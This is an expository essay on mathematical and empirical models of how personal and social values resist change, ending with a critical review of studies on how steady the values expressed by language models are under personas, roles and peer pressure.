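After ten days he is at about 0.38, and after twenty at 0.20. A colleague who adjusts more slowly, with *a* at 0.02, would still be at 0.75 after ten days and would need about 52 days to reach 0.38. Slow adjustment only delays the change, because everyone who stays long enough ends up at 0.1.

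Nothing in this model pulls Paul back once the influence ends, so if he leaves after ten days and meets nobody else who influences him, he stays at 0.38. But if he joins a firm where people treat honesty as worth 0.9, the same rule takes him back up to 0.72 in another ten days. He is only adjusting to his new colleagues, though an observer might think he was returning to his true self.

Some models add a rule that people ignore opinions too far from their own. *Coherent belief and opinion propagation produces more echo chambers* (Kataoka, Euzenat and Hasebe, 2026) gives the example of an argument about a tram line. Alice is fully in favour (1.0), Bob is at 0.6 and Celia is at 0.4. Alice ignores anyone who differs from her by more than 0.4, so she ignores Celia and moves halfway towards Bob, to 0.8.

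With the same limit, Paul would ignore colleagues at 0.1. But a colleague at 0.5 could bring him down to 0.7, and another at 0.3 could then bring him to 0.5, which would be close enough for him to listen to the rest. So a person who ignores views far from their own may still be easy to persuade in small steps.

### Attachment to the starting point

In a model that the sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen published in 1990, people never entirely let go of the view they started with. The full model averages the views of everyone a person listens to. For someone under constant influence from a single source, to which they give full weight, it reduces to:

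*x*(*t* + 1) = *su* + (1 − *s*)*x*(0)

Here *s* is the person's susceptibility. If Paul's is 0.2, he settles at 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.74. If it is 0.8, he settles at 0.26. He stays there however long the influence lasts. This kind of resistance therefore limits how far a value moves, whereas slow adjustment limits only how fast it moves.

We can't tell from one measurement whether Paul is attached or adjusting slowly. If he is attached, with a susceptibility of 0.65, he would settle at 0.38, which is also where slow adjustment would put him after ten days. A second measurement on day twenty would help, because an attached Paul would still be at 0.38 and a slowly adjusting Paul would have fallen to 0.20.

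People often take it for granted that someone attached to an old value will return to it. But the equation doesn't imply this, since once the colleagues have gone there is no *u* to put into it. Perhaps Paul revises his values only when he is dealing with other people, in which case he stays where he was on his last day. To get a return, we have to assume that his starting point goes on pulling after he leaves, with his own current value taking the place of his colleagues':

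*x*(*t* + 1) = *sx*(*t*) + (1 − *s*)*x*(0)

Now his distance from 0.9 shrinks to a fraction *s* of its size each day. If *s* is 0.2, he goes from 0.74 to 0.87 in one day and is almost fully back after two. If *s* is 0.8, he goes from 0.26 to 0.39 in one day and reaches only 0.83 after ten. On this assumption, people who are harder to move also recover faster.

For Paul to return to his starting point, it must also stay the same. If years in the office changed it, he would not go back to the old one. Kiley and Vaisey found that most people's answers vary around a settled baseline. This fits the version of the model in which people return to their starting point, although steady surroundings could produce the same pattern.

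### Mutual support

A value can also last because a person's other judgments support it. *Toward a formalized account of attitudes* (Dalege et al., 2016) models an attitude in this way, as a network of beliefs, feelings and behaviour that influence one another. Believing that snakes are dangerous, for example, makes a person afraid of them.

In the model, each reaction *i* has a state *x<sub>i</sub>*, which is 1 if the person has the reaction and −1 if not. The whole network has an energy *H*, which is higher the more its parts conflict:

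*H* = −Σ *τ<sub>i</sub>x<sub>i</sub>* − Σ *ω<sub>ij</sub>x<sub>i</sub>x<sub>j</sub>*

The first sum covers every reaction, and *τ<sub>i</sub>* is the person's tendency to have that reaction whatever the others are. The second sum covers every linked pair, and *ω<sub>ij</sub>* is the strength of the link. As *Network Structure Explains the Impact of Attitudes on Voting Decisions* explains, energy falls when reactions match these tendencies and when positively linked reactions agree. The probability of finding the network in a particular state is:

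Pr(*x*) = exp(−*βH*) ÷ *Z*

*β* is the pressure towards consistency, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose Nora believes that lying to customers is wrong, feels guilty when she does it, and habitually gives them true dates. With *β* at 1, every *τ* at 0 and each of the three links at 1, the energy is −3 when all three reactions agree. If her guilt alone disappears, one pair agrees and two conflict, so the energy rises to +1. The consistent state is then e<sup>4</sup>, or about 55, times as likely as the inconsistent one. With links of 0.2, it is about 2.2 times as likely, so stronger links make it harder to change one reaction alone.

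Orr, Teti and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Note*, show what this means for persuasion, using an idealised network with a single settled pattern. If the network is in that pattern and someone changes one belief, the other beliefs soon change it back. Changing one belief is likely to matter only if about half the beliefs or more already depart from the pattern. An argument that destroys Nora's guilt may therefore achieve nothing today, but the same argument might shift the whole network after a year of doubts.

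### How much pressure makes a network flip?

To work out how a whole network responds to pressure, we can use a shortcut from physics called a mean-field approximation. It treats every reaction as responding to the average state of the network, *m*, instead of to each neighbour separately. Let *K* be the combined strength of the links, including the pressure towards consistency, and *h* the outside push, which is negative when it opposes the attitude. Each reaction then feels a pull of *z* = *Km* + *h*. It is positive with a probability proportional to e<sup>*z*</sup> and negative with a probability proportional to e<sup>−*z*</sup>, so its average state is:

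(e<sup>*z*</sup> − e<sup>−*z*</sup>) ÷ (e<sup>*z*</sup> + e<sup>−*z*</sup>)

This is the hyperbolic tangent of *z*, or tanh *z*. Since the average state must also equal *m*:

*m* = tanh(*Km* + *h*)

If *K* is below 1, this has only one solution for each push, so the attitude follows the push smoothly. If *K* is above 1 and the push is small, there are two stable solutions, one mainly positive and one mainly negative. The person's history determines which one they are in.

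A growing opposing push eventually makes the positive solution disappear. This happens where *K*(1 − *m*²) = 1, so *m* = √(1 − 1/*K*). We can rearrange the main equation to find the push at that point:

*h* = artanh(*m*) − *Km*

For *K* = 1.5, *m* is 0.577 and *h* is 0.658 − 0.866, or about −0.21. For *K* = 2, *m* is 0.707 and *h* is 0.881 − 1.414, or about −0.53. Strengthening the links by a third thus makes the attitude more than twice as hard to overturn.

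The table shows where *m* settles as someone gradually increases an opposing push and then removes it. The two strongly linked attitudes start out positive.

| Opposing push | *K* = 0.5 | *K* = 1.5 | *K* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| 0.20 | −0.36 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| 0.40 | −0.61 | −0.95 | 0.87 |
| 0.50 | −0.69 | −0.96 | 0.80 |
| 0.55 | −0.72 | −0.96 | −0.99 |
| 0 again | 0.00 | −0.86 | −0.96 |

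The most strongly linked attitude falls only from 0.96 to 0.80 as the push rises to 0.50, but a further increase of 0.05 reverses it. The attitude stays negative after the push ends, and only an opposite push of more than 0.53 would restore it. This is hysteresis, in which a system that has crossed a threshold does not return to its earlier state just because the push has ended.

If honesty works like this for Nora, a colleague who sees her resist a month of pressure can't conclude that she would resist slightly more pressure. If she does give way, her family shouldn't expect her to become honest again by herself, because the links that once kept her honest would now make her dishonesty hard to change.

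The approximation leaves out chance, which can flip a small network before the push reaches the threshold. *Mean-field theory of the general-spin Ising model* (2025) reports that the approximation's accuracy depends on how many elements the network has and how many links each has. It also reports that hysteresis weakens when each element can take more than two values. Since most people can half-believe something, a model that allows only yes and no probably exaggerates hysteresis.

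### Involvement and persuasion

*The polarization within and across individuals* (2020), by Han van der Maas and colleagues, combines such networks with a model of how people influence one another. The strength of the links depends on how involved a person is with the subject. According to *Unfreezing attitudes*, new information shifts the opinions of uninvolved people gradually, while involved people have all-or-none opinions and need more information before they change. Persuading an involved person would therefore mean giving them information without drawing more attention to the subject.

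That is hard to do in an argument, because an argument draws attention to its subject. It may be easier to do through a person's surroundings, as with the sales bell in Paul's office.

### What happens when the influence stops?

The table compares the mechanisms. It assumes that no new influence replaces the old one.

| Mechanism | While the influence lasts | After it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Slow adjustment | The value keeps moving until it matches the influence | It stays where it had got to |
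| Attachment to the starting point | The value moves part of the way and settles | It returns, if the starting point still pulls |
| Mutual support with strong links | The value hardly moves, or it flips | It returns if it had not flipped, and stays flipped if it had |

If people return to their original value after weak influence, either attachment or mutual support could explain it. To tell which, an experimenter would have to apply influence of different strengths to different groups and measure the value again weeks after it ended. If attachment is responsible, people should return even after strong influence, whereas if mutual support is, some should remain at the opposing position.

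The mechanisms can also work together. Nora might have a strong starting point and closely linked judgments, and still adjust slowly to a new employer in matters she has never thought about. (For what happens when researchers put pressure on a language model, see "How steady are the values that language models express?")

### Do real attitudes behave like networks?

According to the network models, people whose reactions are closely linked should have more stable attitudes. Dalege, Borsboom and colleagues tested this in *A Network Perspective on Attitude Strength* (2017), using surveys of 18,795 American adults from nine presidential elections. Respondents said, for example, whether they thought each candidate was honest or knowledgeable and whether he had made them feel hopeful or angry. The researchers grouped respondents by their interest in the campaign and estimated a separate network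 for each group's view of each candidate, 54 in all.

In this study, a network counted as more closely linked if the shortest path between two reactions was shorter on average, with strong links treated as short. The average was 2.44 in groups with low interest and 1.80 in groups with high interest. Groups with more closely linked networks had more stable attitudes between interviews before and after the election (the correlation was 0.66), and their attitudes predicted their votes better (0.71).

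These correlations are high, but they compare groups, and a network that describes a group may not describe any of its members. People with little interest in politics may also answer more carelessly. Careless answers weaken both the correlations between questions, which the researchers used to estimate the links, and the correlation between the two interviews. Carelessness could produce this result even if attitudes did not support each other. The surveys also measured whether attitudes lasted but did not test whether they would resist persuasion.

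In *Using a cognitive network model of moral and social beliefs*, Dalege and van der Does (2022) asked the same 979 Americans about genetically modified food and childhood vaccines four times in about a month. The questions covered moral beliefs, such as whether vaccines benefit children, and beliefs about what doctors, scientists and family think. During the second session, most participants read a message about the scientific evidence for safety.

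The researchers measured the conflict among each person's beliefs by adding up the differences between linked beliefs, giving more weight to stronger links. People with more conflict changed their beliefs more during the second session (*r* = 0.24) and over roughly the next ten days (*r* = 0.13). Weighting the links by strength improved nearly all the predictions. But even the higher correlation explains only about 6 per cent of the variation in how much people changed.

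The message had little effect. About 62 per cent of people became more accepting and 38 per cent more sceptical. Those who were already negative tended to become more negative if their beliefs conflicted. We would expect this if people resolve a conflict by moving to the nearest consistent position, whatever the message recommends.

Carelessness may again explain part of the result, because someone who ticks boxes at random will seem to have conflicting beliefs and will also give different answers next time. In the second session, conflict predicted change equally well among people who received no message, which carelessness would explain as well as the theory does.

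Neither study tests hysteresis. A test would require an influence strong enough to reverse people's attitudes and a later survey to see whether they stayed reversed.

There is also little evidence about which beliefs hold a network together. If some are more central than others, trying to change those should affect the network more. Orr and colleagues describe a simulation by Dalege's group in which pushing the most central reaction gave an average total score of 1.18 across the network, compared with −1.04 for pushing the least central. This is a small effect, since scores typically varied by about 8 points. Several other tests were only correlational, so they didn't show what happens to the other beliefs when someone deliberately changes a central one.

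To change a strongly linked attitude, Dalege and colleagues suggest first weakening the links, for example by making the subject seem less important, then changing the behaviour, and then strengthening the links again so that the change lasts. This order is sensible if the model is right, but someone could also use it to deliberately trap a person in a new view.

### The same equation for a crowd

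A society can resist change even if its members don't. Let *m* now be the average opinion in a population, *K* the strength with which people imitate one another, and *h* an incentive that affects everyone. *Theory of collective opinion shifts* uses a closely related model. When imitation is weak, average opinion follows the incentive smoothly. When imitation is strong, average opinion stays where it is long after the incentive has changed, then jumps.

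*Toward Understanding of the Social Hysteresis* lists possible examples, including persistent problems with vaccination rates and employees who respond late to wage incentives. The sign of hysteresis is that reversing the incentive fails to reverse the behaviour. A delay alone doesn't prove hysteresis, since slow adjustment also produces one.

Imitation can even preserve a practice that its followers dislike. Van de Poel (2022), in *Understanding value change*, distinguishes what people believe is good from what they think others believe is good. He describes the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's work on female genital cutting, which is widespread in countries such as Sudan, Djibouti and Burkina Faso although surveys there show little support for it. If people can't easily talk about the subject, each may conform because they expect the others to punish them for refusing, without knowing that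 the others also disapprove.

The equation shows how this could happen. With *K* = 2, a population still stands at 0.87 in favour of a practice even when everyone feels a private push of 0.4 against it. Persuading individuals that the practice is wrong would then change little, because many already think so. Helping them learn what their neighbours think might achieve more.

The pattern isn't universal. In Chad, support and practice were about equally common, and in Yemen more people supported cutting (41 per cent) than practised it (about 23 per cent). Van de Poel argues more generally that no law governs all changes in values. A mechanism that explains one case may not apply to another.

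### Values as tools for recurring problems

Imitation explains how a society can keep a value, but not why it has that value or why it might come to want another. Van de Poel and the philosopher Olya Kudina proposed an answer in 2022, drawing on the American pragmatist John Dewey. They regard values as tools that help people recognise, analyse and resolve morally problematic situations. People bring these tools from earlier experience and partly share them. A value lasts as long as it helps people deal with such situations, and it comes under pressure when a new kind of problem arises that it doesn't help them resolve.

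For Dewey, value change begins when people feel that something is wrong but cannot yet say what. *A Pluralistic Model of Technology-Driven Value Change* (Nickel, 2025) retells one of van de Poel and Kudina's examples, in which people felt uneasy that the internet could keep their old photographs and messages for ever. They only later turned this unease into a named value, the right to be forgotten.

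De Wildt and van de Poel (2024), in *Modelling Value Change*, describe three ways in which a society may respond:

- In value dynamism, people reinterpret a value, or change its priority, to deal with one situation. The change doesn't spread to society and soon passes.
- In value adaptation, the change spreads through society and lasts longer.
- In value emergence, existing values can't resolve the problem and a new one appears. Sustainability became a value in the 1980s, when older values could not settle the conflict between economic growth and the environment.

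In this account, a value's resistance to change depends on how useful the value is. This explains well why a value might give way after centuries without anyone having refuted it. It explains less well why people keep values that solve no obvious problem. De Wildt and van de Poel accept that values may also give people a shared identity or keep a society stable, but they set aside these functions, which may explain the firmest values. The Israeli settlers and Palestinian refugees who grew angrier when offered money did not treat their claims to land as tools to exchange for better ones.

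### A simulated society

De Wildt and van de Poel turned the account into an agent-based model, a computer simulation in which many simple agents follow rules and the researchers watch what develops. The agents live in a society that has needs, technologies and values. The rules are roughly as follows:

1. An agent picks a need, such as energy, and a technology that can meet it. It prefers technologies that the society's values make acceptable and that agents have often used before.
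2. Using the technology may cause a moral problem or make one worse. Severity runs from 0 to 10.
3. The society notices a problem if it has a value that reveals it. Otherwise the problem stays hidden until it becomes severe enough to be obvious.
4. An agent who notices a problem responds in one of three ways. It raises the importance of the relevant value temporarily, raises it permanently, or tries to invent a technology that fits the society's values. If the relevant value doesn't exist yet, the agent creates it.
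5. The society forgets a value if the problems it addresses have not occurred for some time.

In the researchers' example, a society that values safety and reliability chooses coal over nuclear power. Coal damages the environment, but nobody notices because the society does not yet value sustainability. Eventually the damage becomes undeniable, and people begin to value sustainability. Coal then becomes less acceptable, and somebody may invent wind power, whose noise and effect on the landscape can cause the next problem.

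The researchers ran the model 7,168 times, varying settings such as how quickly the society forgets values, how open it is to change, and how sharply its needs can change. They wanted to know whether the model would reproduce four patterns that other scholars have described.

**Stability.** Societies that quickly forgot their values mostly discovered problems only after the problems had become severe. Societies with longer memories more often discovered problems through values they already had, and their problems were less severe in total. The difference was clearest below about 20 on a memory scale from 0 to 100.

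Problems were worst when a society was closed to change and its needs changed sharply. Open societies had fewer noticed problems but more unnoticed ones, and they created more new problems. This may be partly because they adopted new technologies faster. Openness reduced the total severity of problems only slightly.

In the model, a moral revolution is a large change in the importance of values within a short time. Moral revolutions happened more often when needs changed sharply. Societies faced an average of 7,242 problems before a revolution, compared with 5,549 in general. They also tended to have fewer values just before a revolution, often only two.

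**Lock-in.** This means that a society goes on using a technology that its values condemn. The researchers expected it to result from changing values combined with little innovation, but the simulations did not confirm this. Three combinations produced it:

| Innovation | Temporary value change | Permanent value change | Lock-ins |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Low | A few short ones |
| High | Low | High | Several larger ones |
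| Low | High | Low | Many short ones |

A temporary change in values briefly gets a society out of a lock-in. But if the society keeps using the same technology, the lock-in returns as soon as the values regain their earlier importance. Frequent innovation can help prevent this. A society that rarely has such temporary changes has no quick way out. Its values may change permanently, but it may then take longer to find technologies that fit them.

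### How much does the simulation prove?

The model shows that the pragmatist account is consistent enough to program and that its rules can generate patterns like these. De Wildt and van de Poel acknowledge that they did not compare the results with data from real societies. They also acknowledge that it is often hard to tell whether a result comes from the account or from other assumptions they needed to make the model run.

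The simulation shows less about stability than the researchers suggest. They set how long a society remembers its values rather than letting this develop in the model, and found that forgetful societies cope badly. Explaining why real societies have stable values would also require showing that forgetful societies die out or learn to remember, and neither happens in the simulation. The result on revolutions is partly built into the model too, because its rules make values more important as problems worsen.

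The choice of patterns also made the test easier. The researchers began with a longer list and dropped value pluralism and moral progress, which would have needed a different model. They added stability after noticing that values could disappear from their simulated societies. The model also couldn't produce the best-known kind of lock-in, in which people keep an inferior technology despite having a better one available, as they allegedly do with the QWERTY keyboard. Its agents always switch to an acceptable technology if there is one.

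Like the pragmatist model, the equation for a crowd produces long stability and sudden revolutions, but it does so without any moral problems to solve. If people adopted sustainability to deal with environmental damage, the pragmatist model predicts that the value will fade some time after they repair the damage. If imitation holds the value in place, it should survive until something pushes the other way. Historians could test these predictions by looking for values that outlived the problems they once addressed.

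Ordinary coding errors can also distort the results of simulation studies. Kataoka and colleagues published a corrected version of their study in November 2026 after finding a mistake in the code that analysed the results. The mistake had made every figure they reported for echo chambers incorrect. Five of their six hypotheses still held after the correction.

### Does a society replace its values all at once?

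All the agents in De Wildt and van de Poel's simulated society share one set of values. Nickel objects to thinking about real societies in this way. In what he calls the Simple Change Model, most people give up one set of values and adopt another. On this view, for example, the contraceptive pill and other forces led a whole society to replace chastity and fidelity with sexual freedom during the sexual revolution. Nickel accepts that such replacement happens, but describes two other kinds of change that the model leaves out.

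In emergent change, people acquire new values without giving up any they had. Nickel imagines Jones, a teenager in California in the 1990s who discovers the internet. Jones and others like him come to value open access and playful contact with strangers. Jones is young and had no earlier values about life online, so the new values displace nothing and he feels no conflict at first. Conflict comes later, when people who learned their values online have to deal with everyone else.

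In differential change, groups start with different values and move in different directions. Nickel argues that many African Americans and evangelicals did not experience the sexual revolution in the way it is usually described. Black Americans had only recently regained control over having children after slavery, and that control was insecure. They encountered new methods of birth control alongside forced sterilisation and the stigmatisation of Black fertility, so the pill had a different meaning for them.

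The objection matters for measuring resistance because a society's average can hide both kinds of change. The average for open access rises as people like Jones grow up, even though nobody has changed their values, and an average may stay the same when two groups move in opposite directions. A model with one number for a whole society, such as *m*, would not capture either change.

Nickel also defends the importance of individual experience against the view that social forces explain everything. The philosopher Nigel Pleasants grew up in Britain in the 1960s and 1970s with racist and homophobic attitudes, and can't remember any moment when he gave them up. He concludes that social structure mainly explains the change. Nickel replies that the adjustments may have been too ordinary to remember. The slow-adjustment model supports this reply, since someone who moves 1 per cent of the remaining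 distance each week would cover about 40 per cent of the total in a year without any single moment of change to recall.

Nickel says that his categories still need testing against historical cases. He also leaves open whether Jones holds his new values as a person or only when he is online. Many employees accept close automated monitoring at work but would not accept it at home. When they began working from home, those who had never felt a conflict between the two standards had to decide which one applied.

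## How steady are the values that language models express?

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Researchers can ask it the same question hundreds of times, starting from the same state each time and varying how hard they press it to change its answer. Nobody can do that with a person, so language models allow unusually well-controlled experiments on resistance to change.

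These experiments measure patterns in a model's answers and choices. A model may rate fairness highly in nearly every conversation, but this steadiness doesn't settle whether it has values in a fuller sense. Frankfurt, for example, thinks that a person who cares about something also wants to keep caring about it, and value questionnaires don't test for that desire.

### Ratings, choices and free answers

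A model's apparent values depend partly on how researchers ask about them. In *STONIC*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) tested 22 downloadable models, including versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma, in 35 set-ups on 5,144 situations. The models rated possible responses one at a time, chose between them in pairs, and wrote their own. In one situation, GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to a response about support and financial advice. When it compared responses in pairs, a different one won every comparison. The answer it wrote was about legal options, safety and regaining control.

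Seventeen set-ups produced enough usable answers to compare their rankings of Schwartz's ten values across all three tasks. The median rank correlation was 0.73 between ratings and choices, but 0.50 between choices and free answers and 0.43 between ratings and free answers. The two lower correlations may be partly due to the software that inferred values from the free answers. One of the five inference methods found no values in nearly half the answers, while the other four found some in about 97 per cent.

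*Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2026) similarly reports only weak correlations between the values that five small models expressed in short and long answers. The models were Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 2 7B and OLMo 7B. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (Shen, 2025) found that a model's measured values were only weakly related to the actions it preferred. A steady questionnaire score is therefore poor evidence of how a model will act.

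Models were more consistent in preferring their own earlier answers. Chetvergov and colleagues later had models choose between their own answer and a ready-made alternative, and in all 17 set-ups that met the study's criteria, the model usually chose its own. The median score was 0.79, on a scale from −1 (never choosing its own answer) to 1 (always choosing it). But models often chose their own answer even when it expressed different values from their ratings, so they may have been responding to familiar wording.

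### Two hundred random personas

*Inertia in Moral and Value Judgments of Large Language Models* (Lee, Lee and Cho, 2026) tested whether a model's answers change when it plays different people. The study used seven models from 2023 and 2024: Claude 3 Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and two sizes of Llama 3. Each persona had a randomly chosen age, sex, income, religion, occupation, country and several other details. One was a divorced 33-year-old Muslim farm manager with the highest income level and only early childhood education.

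Each model played 200 personas and answered two questionnaires on six-point scales. One measured Schwartz's values, and the other measured concern for five moral matters: harm, fairness, loyalty to one's group, authority and purity. The researchers calculated an inertia index for each:

inertia = 1 − *H* ÷ log<sub>2</sub> 6

Here *H* is the entropy of the answers, which increases as they spread more evenly over the six options. The index is 1 if every persona gives the same answer, 0.61 if the answers split evenly between two options, and 0 if they spread evenly over all six. The researchers also measured steerability, which is how much the spread of answers with personas differs from the spread without any. Steerability is 0 if the two are identical.

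| Moral concern | Inertia | Steerability | Answers in the two most common options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 0.50 | 0.29 | 91% |
| Harm | 0.46 | 0.29 | 89% |
| Loyalty to the group | 0.20 | 0.47 | 68% |
| Authority | 0.19 | 0.48 | 66% |
| Purity | 0.17 | 0.43 | 62% |

In all seven models, harm and fairness had more inertia than the other three. Personas did affect scores for some of Schwartz's values. In a smaller analysis of three models, the average score for tradition ranged from 2.48 for non-religious personas to 4.32 for Orthodox Christian ones. Religion had a much smaller effect on universalism, and a persona's sex hardly affected any value.

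Lee and colleagues think that alignment training, in which developers train a model to behave as they want, may have made the models' answers on harm and fairness hard to change. But people of every religion and occupation mostly agree that it is wrong to hurt a defenceless animal, so a model that imitated 200 real people perfectly would probably also show more inertia on harm than on purity. To find out whether the models' answers vary too little, researchers would need to compare them with the answers of people who match the personas.

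Some of the other evidence for inertia is weaker than it looks. When the researchers repeated the test with new sets of 200 personas, the results correlated at about 0.99. This shows that 200 personas are enough for a reliable average, but not that individual personas had little effect. Two large opinion polls can give nearly identical results even when the people in each disagree.

The order of the questions also mattered. When Lee and colleagues shuffled the questions, the harm score fell from 0.60 above a model's average rating to 0.14 above it, and fairness moved from 0.29 below the average to 0.04 above. They call the overall pattern stable because the two sets of results correlated at 0.77, but shuffling removed about three-quarters of the extra weight on harm.

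### Instructions, scenarios and roles

A biography is a mild influence, since it doesn't tell the model what to value. In *Probing the Plasticity and Correlation of LLM Value Systems*, Tang, Pan and colleagues (2026) tried six ways of changing how eight models from three families ranked values: direct instructions, scoring rubrics, worked examples, scenarios, persuasion and personas. They conclude that the rankings are not stable. Scenarios had the strongest effect, and the rankings of large models changed much more than those of small ones.

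Large models may simply be better at following prompts. If a model puts privacy first when a user tells it to, we learn that it followed the instruction, but little about how firmly it held its previous ranking of values.

The same problem affects tests in which models play a role. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models from 2025 and 2026: GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, and two versions each of DeepSeek, Qwen and Doubao. The models responded to conflicts between opposing values in Schwartz's circle, such as security against self-direction when a government proposes monitoring everyone's data to prevent terrorism. A model could answer neutrally, as a security official, or as a civil-rights activist.

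In 93 of the 100 pairings of ten models with ten values, the value scored highest when the role favoured it, lower when there was no role, and lowest when the role opposed it. This effect is very regular, but the researchers had asked the models to support the person whose role they were playing, so it doesn't necessarily show that the models' own values changed.

Priorities also shifted when the models weren't assigned a role. The table shows how much each value's score on a six-point scale changed between an ordinary questionnaire and concrete conflicts.

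| Value | Average change | Models that moved in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Tradition | +0.78 | 10 of 10 |
| Self-direction | +0.65 | 8 of 10 |
| Benevolence | +0.64 | 10 of 10 |
| Power | −0.38 | 9 of 10 |
| Universalism | −0.53 | 8 of 10 |
| Conformity | −0.99 | 9 of 10 |

The models rated themselves on the questionnaire, whereas GPT-4o scored their answers to the conflicts. The two kinds of score correlated well on the questionnaire, so the change of scorer probably doesn't explain the whole shift. The conflicts themselves may explain it, because a scenario that threatens a family custom gives a model more to say about tradition than a general question does. Similarly, an activity can activate a value in a person without changing its importance.

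The answers moved only within limits. When models had to make a quick, binding choice with high stakes, they gave less priority to pleasure and more to security and achieving goals. When the researchers described a value negatively, models turned against some values less readily than others.

### Separating the model, the prompt and the reasoning

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, ran a much larger study of 106 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. They took 242 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's beliefs, and put each one in 625 different situations. That made about 150,000 queries per model. They then converted the answers into scores for Schwartz's ten values and divided each score into parts:

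expressed value = prior + effect of the environment + effect of reasoning + remainder

The prior is the model's score when it answers directly, without any added situation. It reflects the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The environment is the situation in the prompt, which varied in economic conditions, social norms, risk to the community and social hierarchy, with five levels of each. The effect of reasoning is the change in score when the prompt includes an instruction to think step by step before answering.

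To describe how far a value moves under pressure *p*, which runs from 0 to 1, the researchers fitted a curve:

displacement = |*χ*|*p* − *γp*²

Here *χ* measures how strongly the value responds to slight pressure, and *γ* measures how much the response weakens as pressure grows. If *χ* is 0.4 and *γ* is 0.2, the first quarter of the pressure moves the value by about 0.09 and the last quarter by only about 0.01. Someone who tested only strong pressure would therefore learn little about how easily the value starts to move.

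The curve fitted the results better than a straight line, but if *γ* is more than half of *χ*, it predicts that the strongest pressure will have less effect than moderate pressure. It also can't describe a value that stays still up to a threshold and then jumps, as an attitude held in place by mutual support would. Because the curve measures only distance, it doesn't show whether pressure made the value more or less important.

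Power, stimulation and hedonism changed most, while universalism and benevolence hardly changed. Reasoning made the models 10 to 14 per cent less sensitive to economic conditions, norms and hierarchy, but 13 per cent more sensitive to risk. The researchers describe the overall reduction in sensitivity as 8 per cent, but the fall they report, from 1.58 to 1.39, is 12 per cent.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues say that models show both "swing", meaning their answers fluctuate, and "rigidity", meaning they keep returning to the same positions. Their most direct demonstration of both was a task that didn't concern values, in which they asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 five times to guess which emoji belonged with a tweet. On more than half the questions, a model gave inconsistent answers, yet its most common answer was often wrong, which shows that a model can fluctuate around a persistent error. The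 survey results are better evidence that something similar happens with values, since the models' scores moved with the situation but stayed within a fairly narrow region.

That region was narrower than the spread of values within any country for 11 of the 21 models in the researchers' detailed comparison. But this compares one model in many situations with many different people. A single person's answers across situations would probably also vary less than the answers of people across a whole country.

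### Do these results conflict?

"Inertia" and "not stable" sound like opposite conclusions, but most of the findings are compatible because the researchers applied different kinds of influence.

| Study | Influence | What the researchers compared |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Random biographies | The spread of ratings across all personas |
| Tang and colleagues | Six methods of changing values, including instructions and scenarios | Rankings before and after |
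| Zhang, Xiao and colleagues | Roles that favour or oppose a value | Scores for each role |
| Zhang, Chen and colleagues | Situations with graded pressure | Distance from the score without pressure |

Random biographies push a model in different directions. A devout persona may raise the score for tradition and an atheist one may lower it, so the average hardly changes. Lee and colleagues found that a model's ranking of values with personas correlated at 0.90 to 0.98 with its ranking without them, but the ranking with personas came from averages over many of them. An instruction or a role pushes the answer in one direction, so its effects don't cancel out.

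The findings about size are also compatible. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* reports that a model's size had no systematic effect on its moral robustness, meaning how little its answers vary when the same persona answers again. Model family had a large effect, and Claude models were the most robust. A large model could answer consistently under one prompt and still change its ranking more than a small model when the prompt changes.

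The studies broadly agree that concern for other people is hard to shift. Scores for harm and fairness changed little when models took on personas, and scores for universalism and benevolence changed little between situations. The studies agree less about power. It was among the values most sensitive to the situation, but Zhang, Chen and colleagues classed it as deeply rooted in two small models, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B, and said prompts could not correct it. In the same paper, they report raising Qwen's power score from 0.44 to 0.85 with a prompt. When they checked their classification on other data, a prompt alone was enough to shift four of the five values they had classed as needing training.

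### Pressure from other models

Developers increasingly have several models work together, so one model's answers can influence another's. Liu, Liu and Shen (2026), in *ValueFlow*, measured this influence for 56 values. A model saw the answers of five others, some of which the researchers had prompted to strongly endorse or reject a value. They scored every answer from 0 to 10 and fitted a straight line:

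model's score = *β* × average score of the others + constant

The slope *β* is the model's susceptibility. If it is 0.4, raising the others' average by one point raises the model's score by 0.4 points. The equation has the same form as attachment to a starting point, with the constant representing the pull of the model's own position. Averaged over all 56 values, susceptibility was 0.61 for Gemma 3 27B, 0.56 for Qwen3 8B, 0.45 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 0.41 for GPT-4o and 0.32 for Llama 3.3 70B.

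In Qwen3 8B, susceptibility was low for true friendship, self-discipline and social power, and high for detachment, being influential and preserving one's public image. Liu and colleagues describe the resistant values as widely shared, which seems an odd description of social power. Perhaps the model consistently rated it low, since low ratings can be as stable as high ones.

Small differences in susceptibility become large when models pass answers along a chain. If each layer passes on a fraction *β* of a shift, 94 per cent of the shift remains after three layers when *β* is 0.98, 21 per cent when it is 0.59 and 2 per cent when it is 0.28. Liu and colleagues tested three values with these susceptibilities and found roughly this pattern. Shifts in the most susceptible value persisted, while shifts in the least susceptible soon disappeared.

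Other researchers have found that models change their answers at a threshold of disagreement rather than gradually. In *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025) told models their previous answer to a yes-or-no question and the share of their peers who had given the opposite answer. One question was "Do you personally value promoting green energy?" Gemini 1.5 Flash changed its answer only when more than 70 per cent of its peers disagreed, but GPT-4o mini changed its answer when only a minority disagreed.

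A model that leans only slightly towards yes can switch to no after a small push, so a sudden change of answer doesn't mean that the model's inclination changed just as sharply. To test for hysteresis, researchers would have to increase the disagreement within one conversation until the model changed its answer, then reduce it and see whether the old answer returned at the same level of disagreement.

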